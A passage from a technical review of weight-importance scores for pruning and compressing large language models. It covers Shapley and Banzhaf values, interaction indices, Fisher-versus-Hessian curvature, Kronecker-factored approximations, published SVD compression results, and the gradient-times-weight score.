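For a large model the fraction is practically the sparsity, so at 20% sparsity the interactions should be weighted by a fifth instead of the half used in the Shapley value. The same reasoning applies to the update game, with the share of trainable weights in place of the sparsity. DualSFT trains 5% of the weights, so a diagonal score, which ignores interactions, may be closer to the right answer than an exact Shapley value would be. However, this reasoning treats the other weights in a mask as a random sample, when they were in fact selected by the same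 score and may interact with one another much more than random weights do.

*Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks* (Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues, 2023) builds the pruning budget into the score for whole neurons. It starts from the Banzhaf index, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every coalition equal weight, which is equivalent to including each of the other players independently with probability 1/2. The paper changes this probability to *d*, so that each of the other neurons stays with probability *d*. For a quadratic payoff, this gives the interactions a weight of 1 − *d*.

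They choose *d* in a separate step. They remove a random fraction of the neurons, drop each remaining neuron with the same probability, and measure how much the network's predictions vary. The predictions vary most at the fraction where the network goes from safely redundant to unreliable, and *d* is one minus that fraction. In tests on small image and text classifiers and on the image network AlexNet, their method gave a better trade-off between size and accuracy than existing methods.

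### Evidence from games with other players

The most direct evidence on budgets comes from data valuation, where the players are training examples. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) analyses a toy set of eight points in four clusters of three, two, two and one. Each cluster is worth the same amount *u*, which a model gets in full as long as at least one of the cluster's points remains. The Shapley value splits *u* equally among the cluster's members, so each point in the cluster of three gets *u*/3 and the lone point gets *u*. Pruning the lowest values first therefore removes all of the largest cluster, although four points could be deleted without losing any cluster.

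Sharing the credit, as with the two left gloves, protects duplicates from pruning while there are few of them. With many duplicates, each share is so small that a pruner deletes the whole group at once.

They found a similar failure on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Pruning by Banzhaf values beat random deletion until about half of the data had been removed. Past that point, values estimated from 10,000 trained models did much worse than random deletion, while rougher values from 1,000 models stayed slightly ahead of it. If noise in the estimates were the only problem, the better estimates should have done better. They also used their own method to search for the best subsets at 5%, 10% and 15% of the data. Accuracy peaked at each subset's intended size and collapsed when they kept slightly more or less data.

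Their remedy is to choose the set as a whole and solve the problem again for each set size. An optimiser picks the examples with the most total influence on the test set, with a penalty when too much of that influence falls on the same test example. The optimisation problem has one yes-or-no variable per player, so solving it directly for billions of weights seems impractical.

*Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control* (2025) treats recorded runs for training a controller as the players. Training on all the runs gave a return of about −16,000, where higher is better. Removing the 20% with the lowest Shapley values gave −222,000, compared with −49,000 for the lowest leave-one-out values and −37,000 for a random 20%. The paper attributes this to the Shapley value's average over all coalition sizes. That may explain why removal by Shapley value did worse than removal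 by leave-one-out value. But something else was probably wrong as well, because removal by leave-one-out value also did worse than random removal, even though leave-one-out measures removal from the full set, which is close to what the test did.

### Joint effects that a quadratic can't represent

All of these budget corrections assume that the pairwise terms are right, but for weights in different layers those terms may have the wrong sign. A signal that passes through two matrices in turn is multiplied by a weight from each. A simple example is two weights in series with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$, both equal to 1. Removing either weight breaks the path and raises the loss by 0.5. Removing both also raises it by 0.5, because removing one already breaks the path. The true interaction is therefore 0.5 − (0.5 + 0.5) = −0.5.

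The second-order expansion gives the interaction the opposite sign. Here $H_{12}$ is 1, so the interaction term is +1 and the predicted increase in loss from removing both weights is 2. Each weight gets a surrogate score of 1, although its true Shapley value is 0.25. The expansion is accurate for small changes: shrinking both weights by a tenth raises the loss more than the two separate shrinkages combined. The terms that reverse the sign at full removal are of third and fourth order, which a quadratic omits. A negative $I_{ij}$ is therefore better evidence that two weights cancel than that they depend on each other.

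A quadratic also has no term that involves three different weights. Suppose any one of three weights is enough to keep the loss at zero, as with $(1-\theta_1)^2(1-\theta_2)^2(1-\theta_3)^2$ when all three weights equal 1. Removing one or two of them leaves the loss at zero, and removing all three raises it to 1, so the true Shapley value of each is one third. But the gradient and the whole Hessian are zero at the starting point, so each surrogate score is zero, and pruning by these scores deletes all three. The same happens with more than three redundant weights.

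*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* defends its pairwise score for attention heads partly on the ground that the triple dividends it measured were negative, which it interprets as redundancy. But negative dividends can still be large enough to matter. Each head's exact value includes a third of every triple dividend it belongs to, so leaving out a negative one makes the scores of all three heads too high. The ranking stays the same only if this error is about equal for every head. Three heads that work only as a trio would fare worse, since they have no single or pair dividends and would all score zero.

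### Redundancy and the case for fair division

*A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, attributes the extra credit that redundant weights receive to the averaging over orders. A redundant weight contributes a lot in the orders where it is added before its backups. Those contributions raise its average, even though pruning starts from a model that contains all the backups.

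The size of this effect depends on the game. Suppose that ten weights, each equal to 1, feed a sum that should equal 10, with the same squared loss as in the three-weight example. Removing one weight raises the loss by 0.5, but each has a score of 5, because the score includes half of its interaction with the nine others. A separate weight whose removal raises the loss by 2 would rank far below them, and the pruner would delete it first. The clusters of training examples had the opposite error, and many perfect duplicates scored too low. A duplicate has no value while others remain and a large value once it is the last one, so a score that averages the two is wrong in both situations.

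The Cooperation Index ranks a weight by how fast its contribution decays as other weights are added, rather than by its average contribution. With *t* = 2 in the three-weight example, restoring $\theta_1$ lowers the loss by 1.5 if $\theta_2$ is absent and by 0.5 if it is present, so the contribution decays by 1, which equals the interaction term. In any quadratic game, the average decay per added weight is the weight's total interaction divided by *n* − 1. At least for a quadratic payoff, the index therefore separates a weight's interactions from its solo effect and ranks by the interactions.

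The paper reports that in backward elimination, which starts from the full model and deletes parameters step by step, its criterion prunes more effectively than the Shapley value and leaves a better set of parameters. This test favours the criterion, however, because each step starts from a nearly complete set, so the small coalitions that inflate a redundant weight's Shapley value never come up. Decay alone also doesn't fully predict the damage from deleting a parameter. In the *t* = 2 case, $\theta_1$ decays quickly and $\theta_3$ not at all, but deleting $\theta_3$ still does less damage because its contribution is small from the start.

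Statisticians have had the same argument about choosing input features. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, use toy counterexamples to argue that the Shapley axioms may work against selection. The symmetry axiom, for example, gives the two left gloves equal scores when a pruner wants to keep only one.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) scores each feature by its smallest marginal contribution instead of its average one. In the paper's example, feature 1 influences feature 2, which influences feature 3, which alone determines the outcome. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, although features 1 and 2 add nothing once feature 3 is known. The smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so only feature 3 is kept. Zheng and Raskutti prove that the minimum works if a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. Two weights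 in series violate this condition, because restoring either one alone has no effect but restoring both does. Both therefore have a minimum of zero, and pruning by this rule would cut the path.

The case for Shapley values is strongest when nobody knows the network's final size in advance. Adamczewski and colleagues argue that an engineer may want to compress a network to any size, so it is sensible to consider subsets of every size. The *t* = 2 case supports them if removing $\theta_3$ does damage of 0.8 instead of 0.2. The solo ranking then deletes $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ first, for total damage of 2, while the Shapley ranking deletes $\theta_3$ and one of the others, for 1.3, the lowest of any pair. For a single deletion, though, the Shapley ranking does worse, because it removes $\theta_3$ (0.8) when removing $\theta_1$ would do less damage (0.5). The method also worked on convolutional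 networks, where Adamczewski and colleagues compressed an image classifier from 79 MB to 3.4 MB.

Shapley's fair division is the right tool for deciding how much of a model's performance to credit to each part, where efficiency and symmetry are desirable. For deleting weights at a known sparsity, the arguments favour a score designed for that sparsity. The experiments supporting this used training examples, trajectories, features and neurons, so how much it matters for single weights in a large language model is still unknown.

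### Reporting interactions separately

A single score per weight doesn't distinguish a weight that does nothing from one whose effects cancel on average. When *t* = 0, $\theta_1$ scores zero, as would a weight that is already zero. Deleting the weight that is already zero is always harmless, but deleting $\theta_1$ is harmless only if $\theta_2$ is deleted too.

Interaction indices solve this by giving each pair its own number. Grabisch and Roubens introduced the standard one, the Shapley interaction index. It takes the joint effect of two players beyond their separate effects, and averages it over the coalitions of everyone else:

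$$\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\left[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\right]$$

In the quadratic removal game, the bracket equals $H_{ij}\theta_i\theta_j$ for every *S*, so the index is the interaction term. An engineer can read the index alongside the Shapley values, but adding the two would count interactions twice, because the Shapley values already include every interaction and sum to the full payoff.

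The pairwise Shapley–Taylor index gives each player only its solo payoff and assigns the rest to pairs, so that the singles and pairs together sum to the full payoff. With *t* = 0, the three weights get 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and the pair of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ gets −1. The total is 0.2, the payoff for removing all three. This list is more useful to a pruner than the scores 0, 0 and 0.2, because it shows that removing $\theta_1$ alone does harm and that removing $\theta_2$ as well cancels that harm.

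*HyperSHAP*, by Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, uses Shapley values and interactions to explain the tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that an engineer chooses before training. They point out that the effect of one hyperparameter depends heavily on the others. A tuning run has few enough hyperparameters to list every pair. A large language model has too many weights for that, but a shortlist of 1,000 weights has 499,500 pairs, which is feasible to list. In the quadratic game, the interaction between two layers is the sum of the terms that pair a weight in one with a weight in the other, and a model with 32 layers has only 496 pairs of layers.

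## Replacing the Hessian with Fisher information

The score formula uses the Hessian only through the product $(H\delta)_i$. We need individual entries of the matrix to estimate how much removing one weight alone would raise the loss, or which other weight could compensate for its removal. No computer can store the full matrix. For seven billion weights it has 4.9 × 10^19 entries, which would take up 196 exabytes at four bytes each, and the symmetry $H_{ij}=H_{ji}$ only halves that. Even the Hessian of a single weight matrix is too large. The larger matrices in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, have 4,096 × 11,008 weights, or about 45 million, so the Hessian of one such matrix has 2 × 10^15 entries and would take up about eight petabytes.

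### Products without a stored matrix

The product $H\delta$ has only one number per weight, and there are two ways to compute it without forming the matrix $H$. One is to move the weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along $\delta$, compute the gradient again and divide the change in the gradient by $\epsilon$. This takes two gradient computations. The other is to backpropagate through the calculation of $g\cdot\delta$, which gives the exact product with a few times the computation of one gradient. It needs more memory because the software has to keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass.

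One such product is enough to compute the full Shapley score of the surrogate game. But the product adds up a weight's interactions with every other weight, and the budget-specific score from the previous section requires the weight's own curvature $H_{ii}$ separately. Extracting $H_{ii}$ exactly takes one product per weight, or seven billion in total. Keeping only the interactions inside each weight matrix takes one product per matrix, which is 224 for Llama 2 7B.

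The Hessian is also unreliable when the weights move a long way. Away from a minimum it has directions of negative curvature, along which a quadratic approximation predicts that the loss will keep falling faster and faster. This is harmless for a small training step, but it can produce absurd scores when a weight is set to zero. Using Fisher information instead solves both problems but loses some accuracy.

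### Definition and relation to the Hessian

Let $p_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to the next token *y* after the text *x*. The Fisher information matrix is

$$F=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)^{\top}\right]$$

The text *x* comes from the data, but the token *y* is a random draw from the model's own predictions. The entry $F_{ij}$ is the average product of the gradient entries for weights *i* and *j*. For any change $\delta$, the quadratic term $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ is an average of squares, so it is never negative.

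The link to the Hessian takes one line of calculus. Differentiating $\log p$ twice gives

$$\nabla^2\log p=\frac{\nabla^2p}{p}-\nabla\log p\,\nabla\log p^{\top}$$

Averaging over *y*, with each token weighted by its probability *p*, turns the first term on the right into the sum of $\nabla^2p$ over all tokens. This sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves $F=-\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2\log p]$, the expected Hessian of the loss. The equality holds for any weights, trained or untrained, as long as the tokens are sampled from the model.

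A model with one weight, $\theta$, and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, illustrates this. Its logit (the raw output the model converts into a probability) is $\theta$ for A and 0 for B, and *p* is the resulting probability of A. The second derivative of the loss is *p*(1 − *p*), whichever token comes next. The gradient is −(1 − *p*) if the token is A and *p* if it is B, so the average squared gradient, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2$, which also equals *p*(1 − *p*).

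*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) gives a formula for the diagonal entries. At a given point in a text, a weight's Fisher value is the variance of the weight's effect on the logits, taken over the tokens the model might produce next. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the logits of "tea" and "coffee" equally barely changes the prediction and gets a value near zero, while a weight that raises one and lowers the other gets a high value.

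### Three departures from the equality

In practice the equality can fail for three reasons.

Most code computes the empirical Fisher, which squares the gradients for the tokens that actually came next in the data. In the two-token model, if the text always continues with A, the empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2$. When the model gives A a high probability, *p* = 0.99, the empirical Fisher is 0.0001 and the true curvature is 0.0099. When the model gives A a low probability, *p* = 0.1, the empirical Fisher is 0.81 and the true curvature is 0.09. The empirical Fisher thus underestimates the curvature for tokens that the model predicts well and overestimates it for tokens that the model considers unlikely.

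The Fisher is the expected Hessian when tokens are sampled from the model, so it can differ from the Hessian of the loss on real text. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the Fisher keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits and drops the curvature of the logits as functions of the weights. They bound the size of the dropped part by the residuals, which are the gaps between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. For text these gaps never vanish, since several next words are usually possible, and they cancel on average only if the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

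A checkpoint is usually not at a minimum of the loss on the scoring text, so the average gradient there is rarely zero. This hurts the empirical Fisher most because, as Kunstner and colleagues show, it equals the covariance of the individual gradients plus the outer product of the average gradient with itself. If the loss were linear with a gradient of 2 for every example, the curvature would be zero but the empirical Fisher would be 4.

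*Affect and Effect* (2026) compared the empirical Fisher, the true Fisher and the expected Hessian on a classifier that recognises emotions from brain recordings. With about 500 samples or more, the empirical Fisher came close to the true Fisher, but the true Fisher could still be a poor substitute for the expected Hessian. The paper attributes this to poor convergence and a misspecified model. Sampling labels from the model, as the true Fisher requires, therefore removes only one of the three errors.

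### The empirical Fisher and its critics

The empirical Fisher is popular because it reuses gradients that training code computes anyway. Its product with $\delta$ needs only one dot product per example, so the removal score becomes

$$\phi_i\approx-\theta_ig_i+\frac{\theta_i}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}g_{n,i}\,(g_n\cdot\theta)$$

where $g_n$ is the gradient on example *n* and *g* is the average gradient. The formula also shows a limitation. Summed over all weights, the second term is half the average of $(g_n\cdot\theta)^2$, and $-g_n\cdot\theta$ is just the first-order prediction of how the loss on example *n* will change. The "curvature" is thus the size of the first-order changes, squared and averaged. *Less is MoE* (2026), which prunes language models with these squared gradients, interprets them in much the same way, as the spread of the first-order change over the calibration text.

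*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already warned that the empirical Fisher is much less useful as a curvature matrix. The usual defence is that the two matrices agree near a minimum, but Kunstner and colleagues pointed out that this requires a model that can represent the true distribution and enough data to find it. In one of their examples, misspecified classifiers reached at least 85% accuracy, against 73% for a correctly specified one, yet their empirical Fisher was badly wrong at the minimum. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the approximation is safe. The approximation also fails when a network is large enough to fit every training example perfectly, because the gradient on each example is near zero and the empirical Fisher vanishes while the Hessian generally doesn't.

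Their experiments concern optimisation, where the algorithm divides the gradient by the matrix, so a matrix that is too small produces steps that are too large. On one regression problem, the empirical Fisher even gave update directions almost opposite to those of the true Fisher. A parameter score multiplies by the matrix instead, so a matrix that is too small can't make the score too large. But the score also includes a gradient term, and if the curvature is a hundred times too small, the ranking depends almost entirely on the gradient term.

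They also point out that estimating the true Fisher need not take more compute. An engineer can draw one token from the model's prediction at each position, treat it as the label and run the same backward pass. The estimate is noisy but unbiased.

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares ways of computing Fisher values for elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects old skills by penalising changes to weights with a high Fisher value. A network learned to classify small photographs in five successive tasks. Its final accuracy was 84.9% with exact Fisher values, 83.8% with sampled labels, 83.3% with data labels and 69.5% without any protection. The choice of labels therefore mattered much less than having a Fisher estimate at all. Computing exact values on only 500 examples gave 84.6% and took less time than sampling labels for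 every example. However, each task had only two classes, whereas an exact calculation for a language model takes one backward pass per vocabulary entry at each position, which for Llama 2 7B comes to tens of millions per text.

### Diagonal, blockwise and Kronecker structures

The full Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so every practical method keeps only part of it. The table compares the options for one 4,096 × 11,008 matrix.

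| Structure | Numbers to store | Memory at 4 bytes each | Interaction terms it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockwise, as a full matrix | 2 × 10^15 | 8 petabytes | Every pair inside the weight matrix |
| Kronecker-factored | 138 million | 0.55 gigabytes | Every pair inside the weight matrix, approximately |
| Diagonal | 45 million | 0.18 gigabytes | None |

The Fisher diagonal for all seven billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes, about twice the size of the model in 16-bit numbers. It is the easiest choice, but it reduces each weight's Shapley value to the effect of that weight alone.

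The blockwise version is more practical than the table suggests, because it can be used without building the Fisher matrix. Limiting the dot product $g_n\cdot\theta$ in the score formula above to the weights of one weight matrix keeps all the interactions within that weight matrix and drops the rest. Xu and colleagues do this in *Model Shapley*. Dropping the interactions between layers may do little harm, because the Fisher gives the same misleading interaction of +1 as the Hessian in the earlier example of two weights in series. The remaining weakness is noise, since a Fisher matrix built from 256 example gradients has a rank of at most 256 and therefore captures curvature in at most 256 of the 45 million possible directions.

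Kronecker factoring reduces this noise by using the structure of a matrix multiplication. Suppose that a layer multiplies an input vector *x* by the weight matrix *W*, and let *d* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For one token, the gradient of the weight in row *a* and column *b* is then $d_ax_b$. The Fisher entry for this weight and the one in row *c* and column *e* is the average of $d_ad_cx_bx_e$, and the approximation replaces it with a product of two averages:

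$$\mathbb{E}[d_ad_c\,x_bx_e]\approx\mathbb{E}[d_ad_c]\;\mathbb{E}[x_bx_e]=D_{ac}X_{be}$$

*X* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix describing which inputs are active together, and *D* is an 11,008 × 11,008 matrix describing which outputs affect the loss together. Two matrix multiplications then give the curvature part of every removal score in the layer, which is $\frac{1}{2}W_{ab}(DWX)_{ab}$ for the weight in row *a* and column *b*.

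Splitting the average assumes that the inputs and the output gradients are unrelated, which is false in general. For example, if a weight sees two tokens, one with *x* = 1 and *d* = 0 and the other with *x* = 0 and *d* = 1, its gradient is zero both times. Its Fisher value is therefore zero, but the factored version gives ½ × ½ = 0.25. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015), which introduced the method (K-FAC) for training, calls this a "major approximation" that is unlikely to be exact under realistic conditions, though fairly accurate in practice. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) corrects part of the error for billion-parameter language models by summing several Kronecker products and then replacing the diagonal with its exact value. The exact diagonal improved the approximation significantly, and computing it requires only the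 squared gradients.

### What off-diagonal terms add

The best evidence on these structures in large language models comes from low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. The standard tool, singular value decomposition (SVD), finds the thin product closest to the original weights. It treats all weights as equally important and performs very poorly on its own. *Complete-SVD* (Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain SVD raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 5.47 to 19,438 with 80% of the parameters kept. Curvature can be used to find changes to the matrix that do little harm to the model's performance.

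Fisher-Weighted SVD (FWSVD) uses a diagonal approximation of the Fisher information. In *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model*, Hua, Hsu and colleagues (2022) explain that it is coarser than a true diagonal because it gives all the weights in a row the same importance. They gave each weight its own value instead and cut BERT, an older language model, from 109.5 million parameters to 66.5 million. The average score over eight language tasks was 69.3 with individual values, 58.2 with row values and 39.0 with plain SVD, compared with 85.4 for the original model. After further training, the scores were 84.4 with individual values and 83.6 with row values.

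Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD (GFWSVD) replaces the diagonal approximation of the Fisher matrix with Kronecker factors. Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity*, search for the pair of factors whose product is closest to the empirical Fisher, which takes 183 seconds for one 45-million-weight matrix in Llama 2 7B. They report that GFWSVD matches or beats the diagonal method on most tasks while removing up to half of the parameters, and that it avoids collapse on Llama 3.

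Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in a re-test, reported in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*. They ran several methods on three models under the same conditions, keeping 90% of the parameters and calibrating on 256 texts from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Method | What it uses | Mistral-7B | Llama 3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
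|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 5.25 | 6.14 | 9.71 |
| FWSVD | Fisher diagonal, one value per row | 9.47 | 42.11 | 16.95 |
| GFWSVD | Both factors, fitted to whole-text gradients | 31.66 | 2,569.75 | 171.49 |
| SVD-LLM | Input factor *X* only | 6.46 | 10.14 | 12.52 |
| KFAC-SVD | Both factors, averaged over tokens | 6.17 | 8.49 | 11.27 |

Thoma and colleagues attribute GFWSVD's poor result to the rank limit. GFWSVD fits its factors to at most a few hundred gradients, so most directions appear to have no curvature, and the compression discards them. Thoma and colleagues' own method, KFAC-SVD, averages over about half a million tokens. The comparison may be unfair to GFWSVD, because they were testing a rival's method and it is sensitive to its settings. Chekalina and colleagues found that GFWSVD's factors were sometimes singular and needed regularisation, a small correction that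 keeps them invertible. But perplexity rose from 6 to 2,570 after compression, which suggests that badly estimated off-diagonal terms can be far worse than none.

On Llama 3, using both factors instead of row values lowered perplexity from 42.11 to 8.49 and raised average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks from 48.9% to 55.8%. On Mistral, accuracy was nearly the same, at 56.9% with row values and 57.0% with both factors. The perplexity gap on Llama 3 was wider with 70% of the parameters kept, at 716 with row values and 16.2 with both factors.

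Most of the gain came from the input factor, which can be computed without gradients. SVD-LLM uses only this factor and already reaches a perplexity of 10.14 on Llama 3. Kalle and colleagues found the same on Llama 2 7B with 80% of the parameters kept, where perplexity was 8.5 with the input factor alone, 21.8 with an output factor alone and 7.5 with both.

These results may overstate how much interactions matter for pruning single weights. Low-rank compression makes small, coordinated changes to every weight in a matrix, so millions of pair terms can have the same sign and add up. Zeroing scattered weights changes the matrix less regularly, so more of the pair terms may cancel.

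Kalle and colleagues also tested the choice of labels. Their KL-SVD method estimates the true Fisher with 64 backward passes per text, while KFAC-SVD estimates the empirical Fisher with one. Across three models and two compression levels, the true Fisher gave higher accuracy in all six cases and lower WikiText-2 perplexity in five. This supports Kunstner and colleagues, but only weakly, because Thoma and colleagues had published better results for KFAC-SVD than Kalle and colleagues got when they reran it. With 70% of Llama 3's parameters kept, perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, was 253.5 for KFAC-SVD in the rerun, 180.4 in the published results and 172.7 for KL-SVD. On Qwen3, the published perplexity for KFAC-SVD (72.3) was lower than that for KL-SVD (82.8). Implementation details such as regularisation seem to matter about as much as the labels.

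The true Fisher was also not the best method on text from other sources, where Kalle and colleagues' main method had the lowest perplexity on both collections in every setting. That method penalises all logit changes equally, regardless of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. Both true and empirical Fisher information are specific to the text used to compute them.

### Tokens or whole texts as examples

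An average of squared gradients depends on what counts as one example, which in language modelling could be one predicted token or a whole text. The two choices give different values because the square of a sum includes the products between its terms. If three tokens have gradients of 1, 1 and 1 for some weight, the sum of their squares is 3, but the square of their sum is 9. For gradients of 2, −1 and −1, the results are 6 and 0.

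The token version is the right target, since a text's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses and its Hessian is the sum of their Hessians. But it takes one backward pass per token, while the gradient of a whole text takes only one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two versions agree in expectation for text the model generates itself. Given the preceding tokens, the gradient for a token drawn from the model's prediction averages to zero, so its product with any earlier token's gradient does too. The same argument works for real text if the label at each position is drawn from the model. These products still add noise to each text's estimate, so the average needs many texts.

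With the real tokens as labels, the products of different tokens' gradients don't cancel. If a model consistently underestimates the vocabulary of medical articles, the gradients of successive tokens push the same weights in the same direction. In a text of 2,048 tokens with identical gradients, the whole-text version is 2,048 times larger than the token version. The whole-text version then measures how consistently the model is wrong about a text, which is useful for deciding what to train but isn't curvature.

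Squaring the gradient of a whole batch extends the problem to products between different texts. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) describes squaring before summation and squaring after it as two different biased estimates of the same Fisher when the labels come from the data. The optimizer Adam squares after summation, and DualSFT takes its diagonal curvature from Adam's running average of these squares. Li and colleagues found that this average worked about as well as the empirical Fisher in six settings. It was slightly worse for pruning an image classifier and nearly identical for FISH Mask, a method that selects weights to fine-tune.

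Kronecker factors avoid most of the computation because one backward pass provides the input *x* and the output gradient *d* at every position. With 256 texts of 2,048 tokens, that gives 524,288 samples. Each sample corresponds to a position where the weight acts, not to a single prediction, because *d* at one position includes that position's effect on all later predictions. The common variant ignores products between positions, and *Mind the Approximation* (2026) distinguishes it from KFAC-reduce, which includes them in the factors. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't justify ignoring them, because the output gradients at two positions can both depend on the same later token. Thoma and colleagues accept the omission because they consider it less harmful than having too few samples.

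Averaging can also make the curvature estimate too small. Training code usually reports the mean loss per token, and squaring the gradient of that mean underestimates the mean loss's curvature by a factor of about the text's length. *MixSD* (2026) describes a safer procedure. It sums the loss over the tokens, processes one text at a time and converts the gradients to 32-bit numbers before squaring them, because a gradient of 0.0001 would become zero when squared in the 16-bit format fp16. Dividing the squared gradients by the number of tokens gives the curvature of the mean loss.

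The scale of the Fisher values does not matter when a method ranks weights by them alone. In van de Ven's tests, squaring the average gradient of each batch of 128 examples did not lower the best accuracy, but reaching it took a penalty orders of magnitude stronger. The removal score, however, adds the curvature term to a gradient term with no adjustable multiplier between them. Mistakenly squaring the average gradient over a text of 2,048 tokens would therefore shrink the curvature term about two-thousandfold and leave a nearly first-order ranking.

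## Computing the scores on a full-size model

Since the blockwise score needs no stored Fisher matrix, one GPU can compute it for all seven billion weights of Llama 2 7B in minutes.

### The gradient-times-weight identity

Let $a_{n,i}=\theta_ig_{n,i}$ be the gradient of weight *i* on text *n*, multiplied by the weight itself. To first order, zeroing the weight changes the loss on that text by $-a_{n,i}$. Let $A_n$ be the sum of $a_{n,j}$ over all the weights *j* in the same block, which is usually one weight matrix. Then, inside the block,

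$$\theta_i(F\theta)_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_{n,i}A_n$$

The proof takes two steps. The Fisher entry $F_{ij}$ is the average of $g_{n,i}g_{n,j}$, so multiplying it by $\theta_i\theta_j$ gives the average of $a_{n,i}a_{n,j}$. Summing over *j* then turns the second factor into $A_n$. A matrix of 45 million weights has about 10^15 pairs, and the formula accounts for all of them with one sum and 45 million multiplications per text.

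Here is an example with two texts and a block of three weights. The second-order part of the score is half of $\theta_i(F\theta)_i$.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* on text 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| *a* on text 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| First-order part | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.1 | −0.35 |
| Second-order part, diagonal | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0875 |
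| Second-order part, blockwise | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0025 | 0.0725 |

For weight 1, the blockwise calculation is (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.2)/2 = 0.08, and half of that is 0.04. The diagonal calculation uses only the weight's own squares, (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.1, and half of that is 0.05.

Weights 2 and 3 swap rank between the two versions. On both texts, weight 2 has the same sign as the block's sum, so removing it along with the others makes the predicted change larger. Weight 3 partly cancels weight 1 on both texts, so removing them together produces a smaller predicted change than the sum of removing each separately, and weight 3's score falls by half the difference.

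Adding the first-order part removes the swap. The full scores are −0.06, −0.12 and −0.0975 in the blockwise version and −0.05, −0.1375 and −0.075 in the diagonal version. Both versions rank weight 1 highest and weight 2 lowest. Interactions change a ranking only if they are larger than the gaps between the first-order parts. This is more likely on text that the model already predicts well, where the average gradient is small.

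Both parts of the score contain $a_{n,i}$, so they combine into one formula:

$$\phi_i\approx\theta_i\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}g_{n,i}\left(\frac{A_n}{2}-1\right)$$

Each text's gradient has one multiplier per block, −0.75 for the first text and −0.9 for the second. For weight 1, (0.4 × (−0.75) + (−0.2) × (−0.9))/2 gives −0.06, as before. A program therefore needs only one running total per weight.

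### Gradient times weight as a score of its own

If $A_n$ is close to zero, the multiplier is close to −1 and only the first-order score $-\theta_ig_i$ remains. Researchers often use this score alone. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses such scores to choose a set of weights to zero. Its appendix shows that the first-order prediction for zeroing the set is the sum of the individual scores, which leaves out the interactions between weights because they appear only in the higher-order terms.

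Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, study this score for its own sake and call it WAG. They prove that it equals minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size, so it measures sensitivity to relative changes, such as shrinking a weight by 1%. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 and a weight of 5 with a gradient of 0.01 get the same WAG score, although ranking by size or by gradient would put them at opposite ends.

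They then zeroed the weights with the lowest and the highest scores in three models with three to twelve billion parameters. Zeroing about 1,500 weights in Llama 3.2 3B, or one in two million, brought performance close to zero on most of the coding, mathematics and common-sense tests. With 8,000 weights zeroed, Qwen3-4B answered a word problem by repeating the name "Greg" endlessly. It still solved the problem when they zeroed the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or size alone.

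This is a problem for pruning by first-order scores. WAG is the first-order removal score, so removing the lowest-scoring weights is predicted to lower the loss the most. A pruner that follows the ranking deletes these weights first, but these deletions were among those that severely damaged the models. The first-order prediction seems to fail badly for weights with extreme scores, whatever their sign.

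The second-order part moves the score in the right direction, because a weight's own curvature term is never negative and grows with the square of *a*, but it isn't always large enough. A weight with *a* = 0.5 on every text has a first-order part of −0.5, and its own curvature adds only 0.125, so it would still look like a good weight to delete.

### The procedure step by step

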